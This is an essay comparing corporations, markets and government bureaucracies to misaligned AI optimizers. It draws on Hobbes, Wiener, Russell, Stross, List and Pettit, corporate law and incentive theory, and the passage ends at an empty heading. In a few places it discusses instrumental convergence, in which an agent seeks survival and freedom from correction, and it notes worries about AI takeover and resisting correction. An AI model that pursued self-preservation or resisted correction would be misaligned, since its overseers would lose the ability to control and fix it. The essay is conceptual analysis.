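# Corporations, markets and bureaucracies as misaligned optimizers

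## Where the comparison comes from and what it claims

The comparison of corporations, markets and government bureaucracies to a misaligned artificial intelligence appears in writing on AI risk, in economics and political science, and in science fiction. Institutions are guided by things they can count, such as profit, prices or the length of a hospital queue, which stand in for what people actually want but can differ from it. An AI system that pursues a badly chosen goal seems to fail in much the same way. Writers who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. Some take it as evidence that AI is dangerous, some take it as evidence that AI is manageable, and others think the institutions are more worrying than AI.

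One small example is a social media company that wants to show its users things that interest them. Interest is hard to measure, so its engineers write software to raise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the site presents. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) points out that the software can do this in two ways. It can find items the user already likes to click on, or it can show items that gradually make the user more predictable, so that the next click is easier to get. Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software can raise click-through by making users more extreme, though nobody at the company asked for that. He also blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, but that is a far larger claim that would need its own evidence, and the mechanism does not depend on it.

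### The vocabulary

The software in this example is an optimizer, a system that searches among possible actions or arrangements for those that score higher on some measure. Click-through is a proxy, a stand-in for something people care about that is harder to measure. An optimizer is misaligned when it pursues an objective that differs from the interests of the people it is there to serve. The term means little unless we specify whose interests we mean. For example, software that raises click-through may serve the company's shareholders very well but its users badly.

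Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. For example, clicks are decent evidence of users' interest until software starts searching for whatever produces them. The click count then also reflects how well the software has influenced users.

The principal-agent problem is a different one. It is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see or specify everything they do. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, mentions the hostile takeover, where directors may fight off a buyer for their own sake when the shareholders would do better to sell. Unlike directors, who have aims of their own, the click-through software does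 exactly what its makers specified, which is to raise the number. People who compare institutions with AI often have both problems in mind at once, but the distinction matters because a better measure might fix the software without changing how the directors behave.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources, survival and freedom from correction. For example, neither a machine for making paperclips nor a machine for curing diseases can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off.

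### From Hobbes to Wiener

The idea that an institution is an artificial creature is about three centuries older than the electronic computer. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by suggesting that automata moved by springs and wheels have an artificial life, since a heart is only a spring and nerves are only strings. He argues that people can also make an artificial man, and that the state is one they have already made. Its soul is sovereignty, and it is larger and stronger than the natural man it exists to protect. Hobbes was recommending such a state, but his account already contains most of the parts of the later argument, in which people build something more powerful than themselves for a purpose of their own and then have to live with it.

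In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) warned that people would hand decisions to machines without asking much about the principles the machines followed. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought a decision-making machine that could not learn would be just as literal-minded. He compared a machine that could learn to the genie in the bottle, because nothing would oblige it to decide as its owners would have decided, or even in a way they could accept.

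He then extends the point to organizations. When an organization uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that its parts are alive. Bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations are "machines of flesh and blood", and anyone who entrusts a decision to them is in the father's position and needs to be careful what to ask for.

Wiener feared that some group of people would use machines to control everyone else, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had thought of them. He was answering Père Dubarle, a French friar who had imagined a machine for governing whole populations that would make Hobbes's Leviathan seem "nothing but a pleasant joke". Wiener thought the machines of his day were far too crude for that, and he did not expect machines to seize control by themselves.

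### Corporations as agents

Kuipers makes the comparison more exact by applying the standard AI textbook's definition of an agent to companies. The textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A corporation has goals, makes plans to reach them and spends resources on carrying out those plans. It holds some of its knowledge in files and databases, and most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through set business procedures, and partly by having one person propose a decision and others check it against the company's priorities before anyone acts. Russell has since listed corporations among the things the concept applies to.

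The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, so meeting it proves little. Kuipers's argument depends more on his claim that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. His evidence is that Apple fired Steve Jobs, its founder, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. Kuipers grants that one could equally describe the episode as politics among senior managers, but he replies that the politics is how the company decides, much as neurons excite and inhibit one another until one response wins. He also says that a corporation has no consciousness, so it cannot feel shame or guilt, and that it lacks the kind of imagination Jobs supplied.

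Kuipers attributes a survival drive to corporations because companies that fail to gather and protect wealth disappear, leaving the ones that succeed. His argument doesn't rely on instrumental convergence, since nobody in a company needs to have reasoned that survival is useful. He adds that a robot may or may not have such a drive, because people design it.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the argument its slogan in "Dude, you broke the Future!", a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He said that artificial intelligence had arrived long ago, as the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". He was mocking a fear he ascribed to Elon Musk, that of the paperclip maximizer. This is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, and it ends up turning the solar system's metal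 into paperclips. Stross said Musk should look at his own companies. Tesla makes electric cars and SpaceX lifts payloads into orbit, but Stross argued that beneath such overt goals every company has the same implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company that fails at this goes bankrupt or is taken over by a larger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goals, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that the money comes in regardless.

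Stross is imprecise about the hidden goal. He says at one point that Musk's companies maximize the return on shareholders' investment, and at another that companies in general maximize revenue. These goals can conflict, since a company can raise its revenue by selling at a loss. His argument from survival doesn't quite establish either goal, because a firm can avoid bankruptcy without making as much money as possible.

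According to a 2017 Boing Boing post about Stross's talk, Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, holds the same view. The post also summarizes Stross's diagnosis that technology billionaires fear the businesses they nominally control and project that fear onto computers.

Russell uses the comparison to explain what is wrong with the usual way of building AI. In what he calls the standard model, people write down an objective and build a machine to pursue it. He notes in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that other disciplines follow the same pattern. Control theorists minimize a cost, statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. This is a problem in every case because people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly outside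 a laboratory or a chessboard.

In a Financial Times column by John Thornhill, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Russell asks readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with a fixed objective, maximum profit, and says that "it has won". That objective leaves out the state of the environment and much else that people care about. Economists call environmental damage of this kind an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in the price. Russell says of the industry, "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine", and Wiener had said nearly the same thing. The example treats many rival firms as a single player, which raises the question of what holds them together. Russell's remedy for AI is to build machines that are unsure of the true objective and therefore keep checking with people.

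### Systems that summarize

In these versions, the institution is something like an agent with the wrong goal. Another group of writers bases the comparison on information, and their version doesn't depend on the institution having a goal.

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the Singularity has already happened. Some futurists use the term for a future moment when technology will begin to change faster than anyone can predict and will transform human life. Shalizi says it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He finds all the expected signs in the nineteenth century, including unpredictable exponential growth, the fusion of people and machines, and "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing". These systems are the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public or private,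 and he says they have a relentless drive to expand. "Drive" is the best word he can find, because he considers "agenda" and "purpose" too human for systems that calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence.

Richard Danzig's *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that the three share two features. Each takes in information in a few standard forms, which are digits for a machine, prices for a market and the entries on a form for a bureaucracy. Each then finds patterns in that information without a theory of why they hold, much as people can use a falling barometer to predict rain for years without knowing why it works. A market, for example, can price wheat or a Rembrandt without any theory of what either is for. Danzig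 thinks these two features explain the familiar complaints that AI is opaque, brittle and short of common sense, and that people have long made the same complaints about bureaucracies and markets. He was describing the deep learning of January 2022, and his claim that machines cannot form concepts now looks weak, though his point about narrow inputs has held up better.

Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell have since developed the fullest account of this kind. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, begins with a cartoon then circulating among people who discuss AI. It showed a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce and act on language) as a shoggoth, one of H. P. Lovecraft's shapeless monsters, wearing a smiling mask. Farrell accepts the picture and says that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too, because they all condense more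 human knowledge than any one mind could hold. The clearest case is Friedrich Hayek's account of prices. A maker of car batteries does not need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs, because the price already summarizes what the miners and the other buyers know.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, meaning a simplified representation that tries to keep the main features of something complicated. Macaques in a troop, for example, roughly agree on which animal would beat which in a fight, so they don't have to remember every encounter. A society of millions needs impersonal coarse-grainings, such as prices, official categories and opinion polls. Following the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, Farrell and Shalizi argue that people need these summaries because they have limited minds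 and live in a complicated world, so they mostly settle for what is good enough. On this view, a language model is another coarse-graining, of an enormous body of text.

Every coarse-graining permanently discards detail, and the losses are uneven. A statistical model achieves good average performance by doing worse in rare situations, so it tends to work badly for small groups and for anything new. A government form has the same problem when a citizen's life fits none of its boxes. A proxy is a summary of this kind that somebody has turned into a target, but a category can hurt the people it fits badly even before anyone tries to maximize anything.

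Farrell and Shalizi deny that any of these systems has intentions. People have always tended to treat nations and markets as persons with plans, and they think people who expect language models to become self-motivated agents are making the same mistake. This is easier to accept about a price than about an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and take actions. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, shows how easily the two traditions mix. He applies Stross's language of "slow-AI" to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which he describes as information processors made of rules and norms.

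### Three conclusions

One conclusion drawn from the comparison is that AI is dangerous, because institutions already show the pattern. Russell uses the oil industry to make this argument. People gave a system a simple objective that left out things they valued, and by the time they noticed, the system could resist correction. If that can happen with a system made of people, who can at least object, then a more capable machine with the same flaw should be harder to stop. The argument also depends on the premise that the failure gets worse as the optimizer gets better.

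Danzig draws nearly the opposite lesson, that comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies "normalizes" it, since people have long lived with opaque, inhuman systems and have learned to regulate them. He suggests treating an AI system like a junior official, with probation followed by supervision, audit, and promotion or removal based on results. Farrell offers a different reassurance, that machine learning systems will not rise up against people any more or less than markets and bureaucracies already have. Neither promises an easy transition. Danzig quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who called the coming of the market system an "agony" that lasted from the thirteenth century until well into the nineteenth. Danzig expects people to have much less time to adjust to AI. His conclusion depends on AI remaining enough like an institution for the old methods to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky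 and Katja Grace, who write about AI risk, have each examined how close the similarity is.

Kuipers and Stross think the institutions are the real danger. Kuipers calls the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots "very small" and says that people already share the planet with artificial agents that control much of its wealth and influence its politics. He thinks these agents are more likely to subjugate humanity, as humans have subjugated dairy cows, than to drive it extinct, though he also thinks people can still prevent this. Stross sees little evidence that humanlike, self-directed AI is coming soon, but plenty that companies have bent the law to suit themselves. On this view, AI matters mainly as a tool of the older systems. People can hold this view without dismissing AI. Danzig, who thinks AI is manageable, also says the most immediate concern is how bureaucracies and markets will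 use it, and Wiener had earlier argued that the danger lies in what people do with the machine.

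## Whether firms, markets and states have goals of their own

Kuipers treats a company as an agent with aims of its own, while Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets or bureaucracies have intentions. Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish companies and states, which can be group agents, from markets, which are not. Philosophers define a group agent as an organized collective that has its own beliefs, aims and capacity to act, and whose attitudes do not reduce member by member to those of the people in it.

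*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent, which Christian List developed with Philip Pettit. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. And it can act on its surroundings to satisfy its motivational states, guided by its representational states. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't mention consciousness or a brain, so List thinks biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all support an agent. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as the hardware.

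### Applying the test

An airline considering new aircraft has forecasts of passenger numbers and fuel prices, which represent the world. It has a plan and a budget that its board has adopted, usually with profit as the stated goal. Its staff can sign the contracts, and it changes its order when the forecasts change. So the airline meets all three conditions. List adds that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

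States meet the test for having goals in much the same way. They gather information through intelligence assessments and statistics, adopt policies, and use armies and tax offices to carry them out. During the Cold War, scholars modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game, each choosing its moves in light of what the other might do.

A wheat market roughly meets the first condition, because the price reflects what traders know about the harvest. It lacks the other two. Buyers want a low price and sellers a high one, but the market itself has no preferred price, and no body can compare the price with an aim and act on the result. The company that runs a commodity exchange is different, since it has a board and can meet all three conditions. According to *Groups as fictional agents*, Pettit accepts that calling the bond market or the electorate an agent is sometimes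 only a metaphor. Cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent either. List thinks that workers on strike remain individual agents acting together.

How much it means to pass the test depends on how strictly we apply it. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, count anything as an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so the same robot can be an agent at work and a piece of metal at the scrapyard. *Instrumental Robots* uses List and Pettit's conditions and finds them so easy to satisfy that a Go-playing program probably does. List has since become more demanding. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he says that we over-interpret a thermostat or a chess computer if we see it as making choices, because a mechanical description explains its behaviour just as well. The wheat market fails this stricter test too, because supply and demand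 explain the price without any wishes beyond those of the traders.

The stricter standard makes it harder to say that firms have goals, though. If the wishes of a firm's managers and owners explained everything it did, we would not need to attribute goals to the firm itself. List and Pettit reply that a group's view can differ from the views of its members, and they use a small voting puzzle to show this.

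### Three directors and a factory

Suppose the three directors of a company are deciding whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build it if demand for the product will grow and the company can borrow cheaply, but not otherwise.

| Director | Will demand grow? | Can the company borrow cheaply? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
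| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board decides every question by majority vote, the company officially holds that demand will grow, that borrowing is cheap, that these two facts are enough to justify building the factory, and that it should not build the factory.

Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Philip Pettit (2003) showed how widely it applies and called it the discursive dilemma. The board can let all three votes stand and be inconsistent. It can follow the votes on the premises and build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. Or it can keep the vote against the factory and reverse its vote on one of the premises,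 such as by recording that borrowing will be expensive when two directors think it will be cheap. Both ways of staying consistent commit the company to a view that most of its directors reject.

Pettit also describes a more extreme case, in which three workers own a firm. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise has the support of two workers. If the firm bases its decision on the majority's view of each premise, it will buy the device even though none of the workers supports doing so.

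A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that when two or more people judge at least two separate propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can meet four requirements at once: (1) accept every consistent combination of opinions the members might hold, (2) treat all members equally, (3) settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the opinions on that proposition, and (4) always give a complete and consistent result. A board that reasons from the premises gives up the third requirement, because its directors' opinions on whether to build the factory no longer decide the question.

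Pettit thinks it gets harder over time for a group to put up with being inconsistent. He imagines a political party that votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September on the rest of the budget. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other things, another wants to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but the majority votes add up to more spending on everything and no new taxes. A party that promised this would become a laughing-stock, and it could not carry out all its promises. So it has to let its earlier decisions govern the later one at least sometimes, even when most members would now vote the other way. A company that has signed loans and hired staff for a project is in a similar position.

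This matters for the comparison with AI because an organization can do something none of its members want without anyone being disloyal. A, B and C all voted honestly, so more honest directors would not help here, though they might with a principal-agent problem.

Real directors may not vote sincerely. If B knows that the premises will decide the matter, he can block the factory by voting against the forecast of growing demand, even though he believes it. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the board rejects the factory. The company still has a consistent view on record, but explaining why it holds that view requires looking at B. Pettit's argument also starts with members who vote as equals, unlike those of most companies, though he thinks it still holds when their roles are unequal.

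### Individuals, coalitions and routines

The philosopher H. D. Lewis rejected collective agency in 1948, during the debate over whether the Germans as a nation were responsible for the atrocities of the Second World War. According to Willem Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Lewis argued that respecting the dignity of individuals requires accepting that only individuals act and answer for what they do. On this view, talk of a collective agent is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Manuel Velasquez later argued that companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because only people have conscious minds in which intentions can exist. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) likewise calls corporations aggregations of humans whose decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders.

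The workers' firm is a hard case for Lewis, since its decision can't be shorthand for individual decisions that nobody made. He could reply that three people still chose the procedure and carried out the result, and that they should answer for it. List agrees that people are responsible when they knowingly carry out, authorize or design what a group does, but he doubts that this always accounts for all the harm. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

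This dispute is still open. Fourie sorts agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He classes the legal agency of companies as conventional, their moral agency as contested, and both kinds of agency as controversial for an individual AI system. But we can learn little about an entity's goals from its legal status. A shell company with no staff can own property and owe money without having any views beyond its owner's. And a company with only "as-if" intentions could still plan a campaign against a new regulation, so the comparison with AI does not require an answer to Velasquez.

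Another objection is that organizations, even if they act, may not each have one stable goal. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. The goals change with the bargaining, and the members never fully resolve their conflicts. Cyert and March also drew on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough. Such a firm may well meet List's three conditions at any given moment, but it is a much weaker optimizer than the paperclip maximizer because it doesn't try to maximize any single quantity.

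Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, raised similar doubts about governments. Most analysts asked what the Soviet Union hoped to gain by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, as if one person had made the decision. Allison proposed two other kinds of explanation. A government's action may be the output of large organizations following their standard procedures, or the result of bargaining among officials with different aims. He compared this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Viewers would assume that each side had one player, but several departments might each be moving their own pieces by a fixed routine. Or a few players might share the pieces and compete with one another, so that the player controlling the black rook lets a black knight be captured to make the rook the main guardian of the palace.

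Allison's other example is the Soviet Union, which in the 1960s was paying for an expensive missile defence while its relations with the United States improved. He points out that this is puzzling only if we assume that one agent chose both policies.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complain that Allison never makes his assumptions clear, and that his routine and bargaining models overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. They also note that officials who share all their goals can still fail to coordinate, so muddled policy does not prove that officials have rival aims. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book did not explain the crisis.

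List's answer to this kind of objection is that a group can be an agent even when its members disagree bitterly, as long as we need the group's own goals to explain what it does overall. So whether a government is an agent is partly an empirical question, and the answer can vary from one policy to another. A state that repays its debts under successive ruling parties looks like an agent in that respect, even if its ministries work against each other on something else.

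### What a market does without a goal

Markets fail the test, but they can still favour some outcomes over others. Suppose forty paper mills share a river. Half clean their waste, which adds five per cent to their costs, and the rest pour it into the river. Buyers look only at price and quality, so the clean mills slowly lose customers until most have closed or copied their rivals. No mill owner needs to have wanted a dirty river. Some may have stopped cleaning only because they kept putting off repairs to a broken pump. The market has no procedure for deciding anything, but firms must cover their costs to stay in business. It is therefore an optimizer in a loose sense, because firms try many arrangements and the ones that do well on a single measure continue.

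An agent that pursues a goal and a process that selects as if it had one can produce the same results for years, but they respond differently when a new obstacle appears. If the government announces that it will ban dumping in two years, a mill company can immediately sue, move abroad or ask for an exemption. Selection can't respond until firms have failed as a result, because it can only remove arrangements that have already lost money and keep ones that somebody has already tried. The price of paper may jump on the day of the announcement, but only because traders look ahead.

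List's test helps with Russell's example of the fossil fuel industry. Each oil company can pass it, but the industry as a whole passes only if the companies have set up something that decides for them, such as a cartel. Otherwise, "it has won" describes the combined effect of selection and many separate agents with similar interests. Nick Land's claim that capital itself is an agent faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

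Much of the comparison with AI depends only on selection, not on whether firms have goals of their own. Goodhart's law is one example. Low costs at the mills may once have been a sign of efficient production, but after years of competition they are also a sign of dumping. Kuipers's argument about survival and Stross's about bankruptcy also need only selection.

Instrumental convergence, by contrast, applies only to agents that can plan ahead. Selection can favor firms that hoard cash, but it protects firms only against the kinds of trouble that ruined earlier ones. Russell's worry that a system will resist correction also applies only to agents, at least if the resistance includes hiding evidence or preparing for a law that has not yet passed.

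Selection can also produce agents. Many of the firms that survive in a market have plans, although the market itself has none. Training a language model, which involves repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, may have a similar effect. List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training could give a model internal states that work like beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. This could happen even though the training never refers to belief or truth. They consider whether any particular model has such states to be largely an empirical question.

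## Profit and share price as a target

Most companies that pass List's test for agency have profit as their stated goal, but few people want companies to exist for profit rather than for the bread, bridges and medicine they supply. Several people convey this purpose before it reaches a manager as a numerical target, and each of them replaces it with something easier to check.

Patients want insulin pumps that work for years. Most owners of a company that makes the pumps can't judge their quality, and many are savers who hold shares through a pension fund. But they can see whether the company makes a profit, which is decent evidence that buyers value the pumps at more than they cost to make. The owners elect a board of directors, which hires a chief executive. The board meets several times a year and can't watch her work either, so it writes a pay contract that gives her shares she can sell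 after a few years. Her wealth then depends on the share price, which reflects what investors expect the company to earn. To judge its prospects, investors compare its quarterly earnings with analysts' forecasts. Through these steps, a target such as earnings of $1.90 a share this quarter has replaced the original goal of reliable pumps.

How much this quarter's share price matters to a chief executive depends on when she sells her shares. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) models her wealth as her salary, plus the value of the shares she sells now, plus the expected value of those she will sell later. If she owns 500,000 shares and plans to sell 50,000 this quarter, an extra dollar on the current price earns her $50,000. She gains on the other 450,000 only if the price is still higher when she sells them.

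These substitutions are reasonable but incomplete. Profit leaves out patients who can't pay, and the share price doesn't reflect what investors can't see, such as a shortcut in testing that will cause failures in six years.

### The case for a single target

Shareholder value is the financial worth of a company to its owners, usually measured by share price and payouts. Its best-known defenders saw it as a restraint on executives. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a social cause is spending the owners' money, or the customers' if he raises prices, or the staff's if he holds down wages. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax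 and deciding how to spend it without having been elected.

Critics often leave out Friedman's condition about the rules. An earlier version of his argument from 1962, which Elrick and Thies quote, requires "open and free competition without deception or fraud". So his argument doesn't excuse a company that lies about its pumps, though it depends on someone else writing good rules.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling asked in 1976 what owners lose when managers have other aims. Suppose a woman who owns a whole company spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office. She bears the full cost. If she has sold 95 per cent of the shares, she bears only $5,000 but still gets the full benefit of the office. The other owners can pay auditors to watch her, and she can accept restrictions to reassure them, but some loss will remain. Jensen and Meckling called the total cost of the monitoring, the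 restrictions and the remaining loss "agency costs". Paying managers in shares is one way to reduce them.

Jensen and Meckling saw the firm as a legal fiction, a set of contracts among individuals, with no goal of its own. They thought it behaved like a market. List and Pettit's voting puzzle is an argument against that view, but the case for shareholder value doesn't depend on it, because a target can restrain managers whether or not the firm has a goal of its own.

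Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, attacked the idea that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company. If the pump maker closes an old factory, investors gain, workers lose, and patients may get cheaper pumps. A manager who must serve all three groups can defend closing it or keeping it open, so nobody can show that she failed. Jensen argued that it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension. He made the same complaint about the balanced scorecard, a management method that tracks several measures side by side but produces no single score for telling good performance from bad. He wanted managers to be scored on the long-run value of the whole firm, debts included, which is quite different from this quarter's earnings.

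The logical point shows only that a maximizer needs a single score, and profit minus a million dollars for each injured patient is also a single score. To argue that the score should be market value, Jensen relies on the economic result that social welfare is highest when every firm maximizes its market value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and that every good has a price. Those conditions are demanding, and a pump maker whose patients can't easily switch brands already fails the one about monopolies.

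### What shareholders might want instead

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that managers should serve the owners, but deny that the owners care only about money. Friedman could answer that the company should earn the money and let shareholders give it to whatever causes they like. This works for an opera house, because a shareholder can donate as cheaply as the company can, but not when the company's own production does the damage. If a chemical company saves $1 million by dumping waste in a river that costs $5 million to clean up, shareholders who care about the river would rather do without the $1 million.

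In a lecture, Zingales (2019) asked whether Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off unwanted gas, even if shareholders lost money. He and Hart would let shareholders vote on such questions. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out that a vote also addresses Friedman's worry about self-appointed benefactors, because managers could no longer choose the cause alone. Shareholders who want only profit would vote against the proposals.

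Hart and Zingales warn that takeovers can undermine their proposal to let shareholders vote on company policy. If a company has stopped dumping waste in a river, a bidder who plans to resume can offer more than the clean company is worth. Each small shareholder may accept, reasoning that one sale won't decide the outcome. They call the result amoral drift. The proposal also aligns the company only with its shareholders. People living beside the river can't vote unless they own shares, so they depend on how much the shareholders care about them.

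### What the law requires

American law requires directors to work for the shareholders, but courts mostly refuse to check how well they do it, so the common claim that the law orders companies to maximize profit is not quite accurate. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it in good faith, with adequate information, and in the honest belief that it would benefit the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, the judge won't ask whether another choice would have earned more. A board can raise wages or close a polluting factory as long as it can explain how that might help the company in the long run.

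The usual evidence for a strict duty is *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to cut car prices and employ more people. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and made Ford pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let him go ahead with the huge new plant the brothers wanted to stop, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

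Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the closest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, the classified advertising site, charged for very few of its advertisements, and eBay owned a minority of its shares. The two controlling shareholders adopted a poison pill, a defence against takeovers, to protect the site's public-spirited culture even after their deaths. The judge struck down the pill because they admitted it was not meant to increase the company's value for its stockholders. He didn't order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Delaware law comes closest to a real duty to maximize when a board sells control of the company for cash. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, the board must then seek the best price it can reasonably get.

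Recent changes have left this position largely intact. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Amendments to Delaware's corporate law in 2025 gave boards more protection when they make deals with controlling shareholders, but did not change the purpose of a company. Founders who want a different purpose can form a public benefit corporation, which Delaware has allowed since 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

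Hart and Zingales argue in *The New Corporate Governance* that court rulings have helped keep shareholder value as the corporate goal despite its economic weaknesses. Even so, investors are a greater threat to a chief executive than judges are, because investors can vote out her board or sell their shares to a bidder who will replace her.

### Paying for one task out of two

A target can also misdirect people who have no wish to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks, some of which her employer can measure and some of which it can't. She receives w = αx + β, where x is her measured output, α is the bonus per unit and β is a fixed wage. With two tasks, only the first of them measured, the best bonus is:

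α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more burdensome for the worker as she does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes when she puts more effort into the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when measurement is noisy (a high σ₁²) and the worker dislikes risk (a high r), because the bonus then makes her income depend partly on chance. The numerator shrinks it when the two tasks compete for her attention.

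Suppose a technician at the pump company earns a fixed wage and chooses to spend 20 hours a week assembling pumps and 20 hours testing them. The company can count finished pumps but can't see how carefully she tests. Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ be 10 and C₁₂ be 5, in dollars. If the company adds a bonus of $30 for each hour's worth of pumps, she does best by assembling for 24 hours and testing for 18.

Assembly has risen by a fifth, but the bonus can still lose the company money. Suppose an extra hour of assembly is worth $60 to the company and an hour of testing is worth $150. The company has then gained $240 from assembly and lost $300 from testing, before paying the bonus. The top line of the formula is 60 − 150 × 5/10, or −15, so any positive bonus is a mistake. If an hour of testing were worth only $80, the top line would be 20, and the company should pay a bonus of $20 if it can count pumps exactly.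 A manager who forgot about testing would pay $60.

This result holds because the tasks compete with each other. If careful testing made assembly easier, C₁₂ would be negative and the company should pay a larger bonus than it would for assembly alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The job is worthless without some care that nobody can measure, and time spent on care is as tiring as time spent on speed. Any bonus for finishing early would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems right for most builders and teachers.

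Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to give assembly and testing to different people and pay a strong bonus only to the assembler. The second is to let the worker own what she might otherwise neglect. In the fast-food chains Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees own their restaurants and keep at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Paying a chief executive in shares is meant to apply the second remedy, but it works only to the extent that investors can see what she is neglecting before she sells her shares.

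### Leaving something out of the objective

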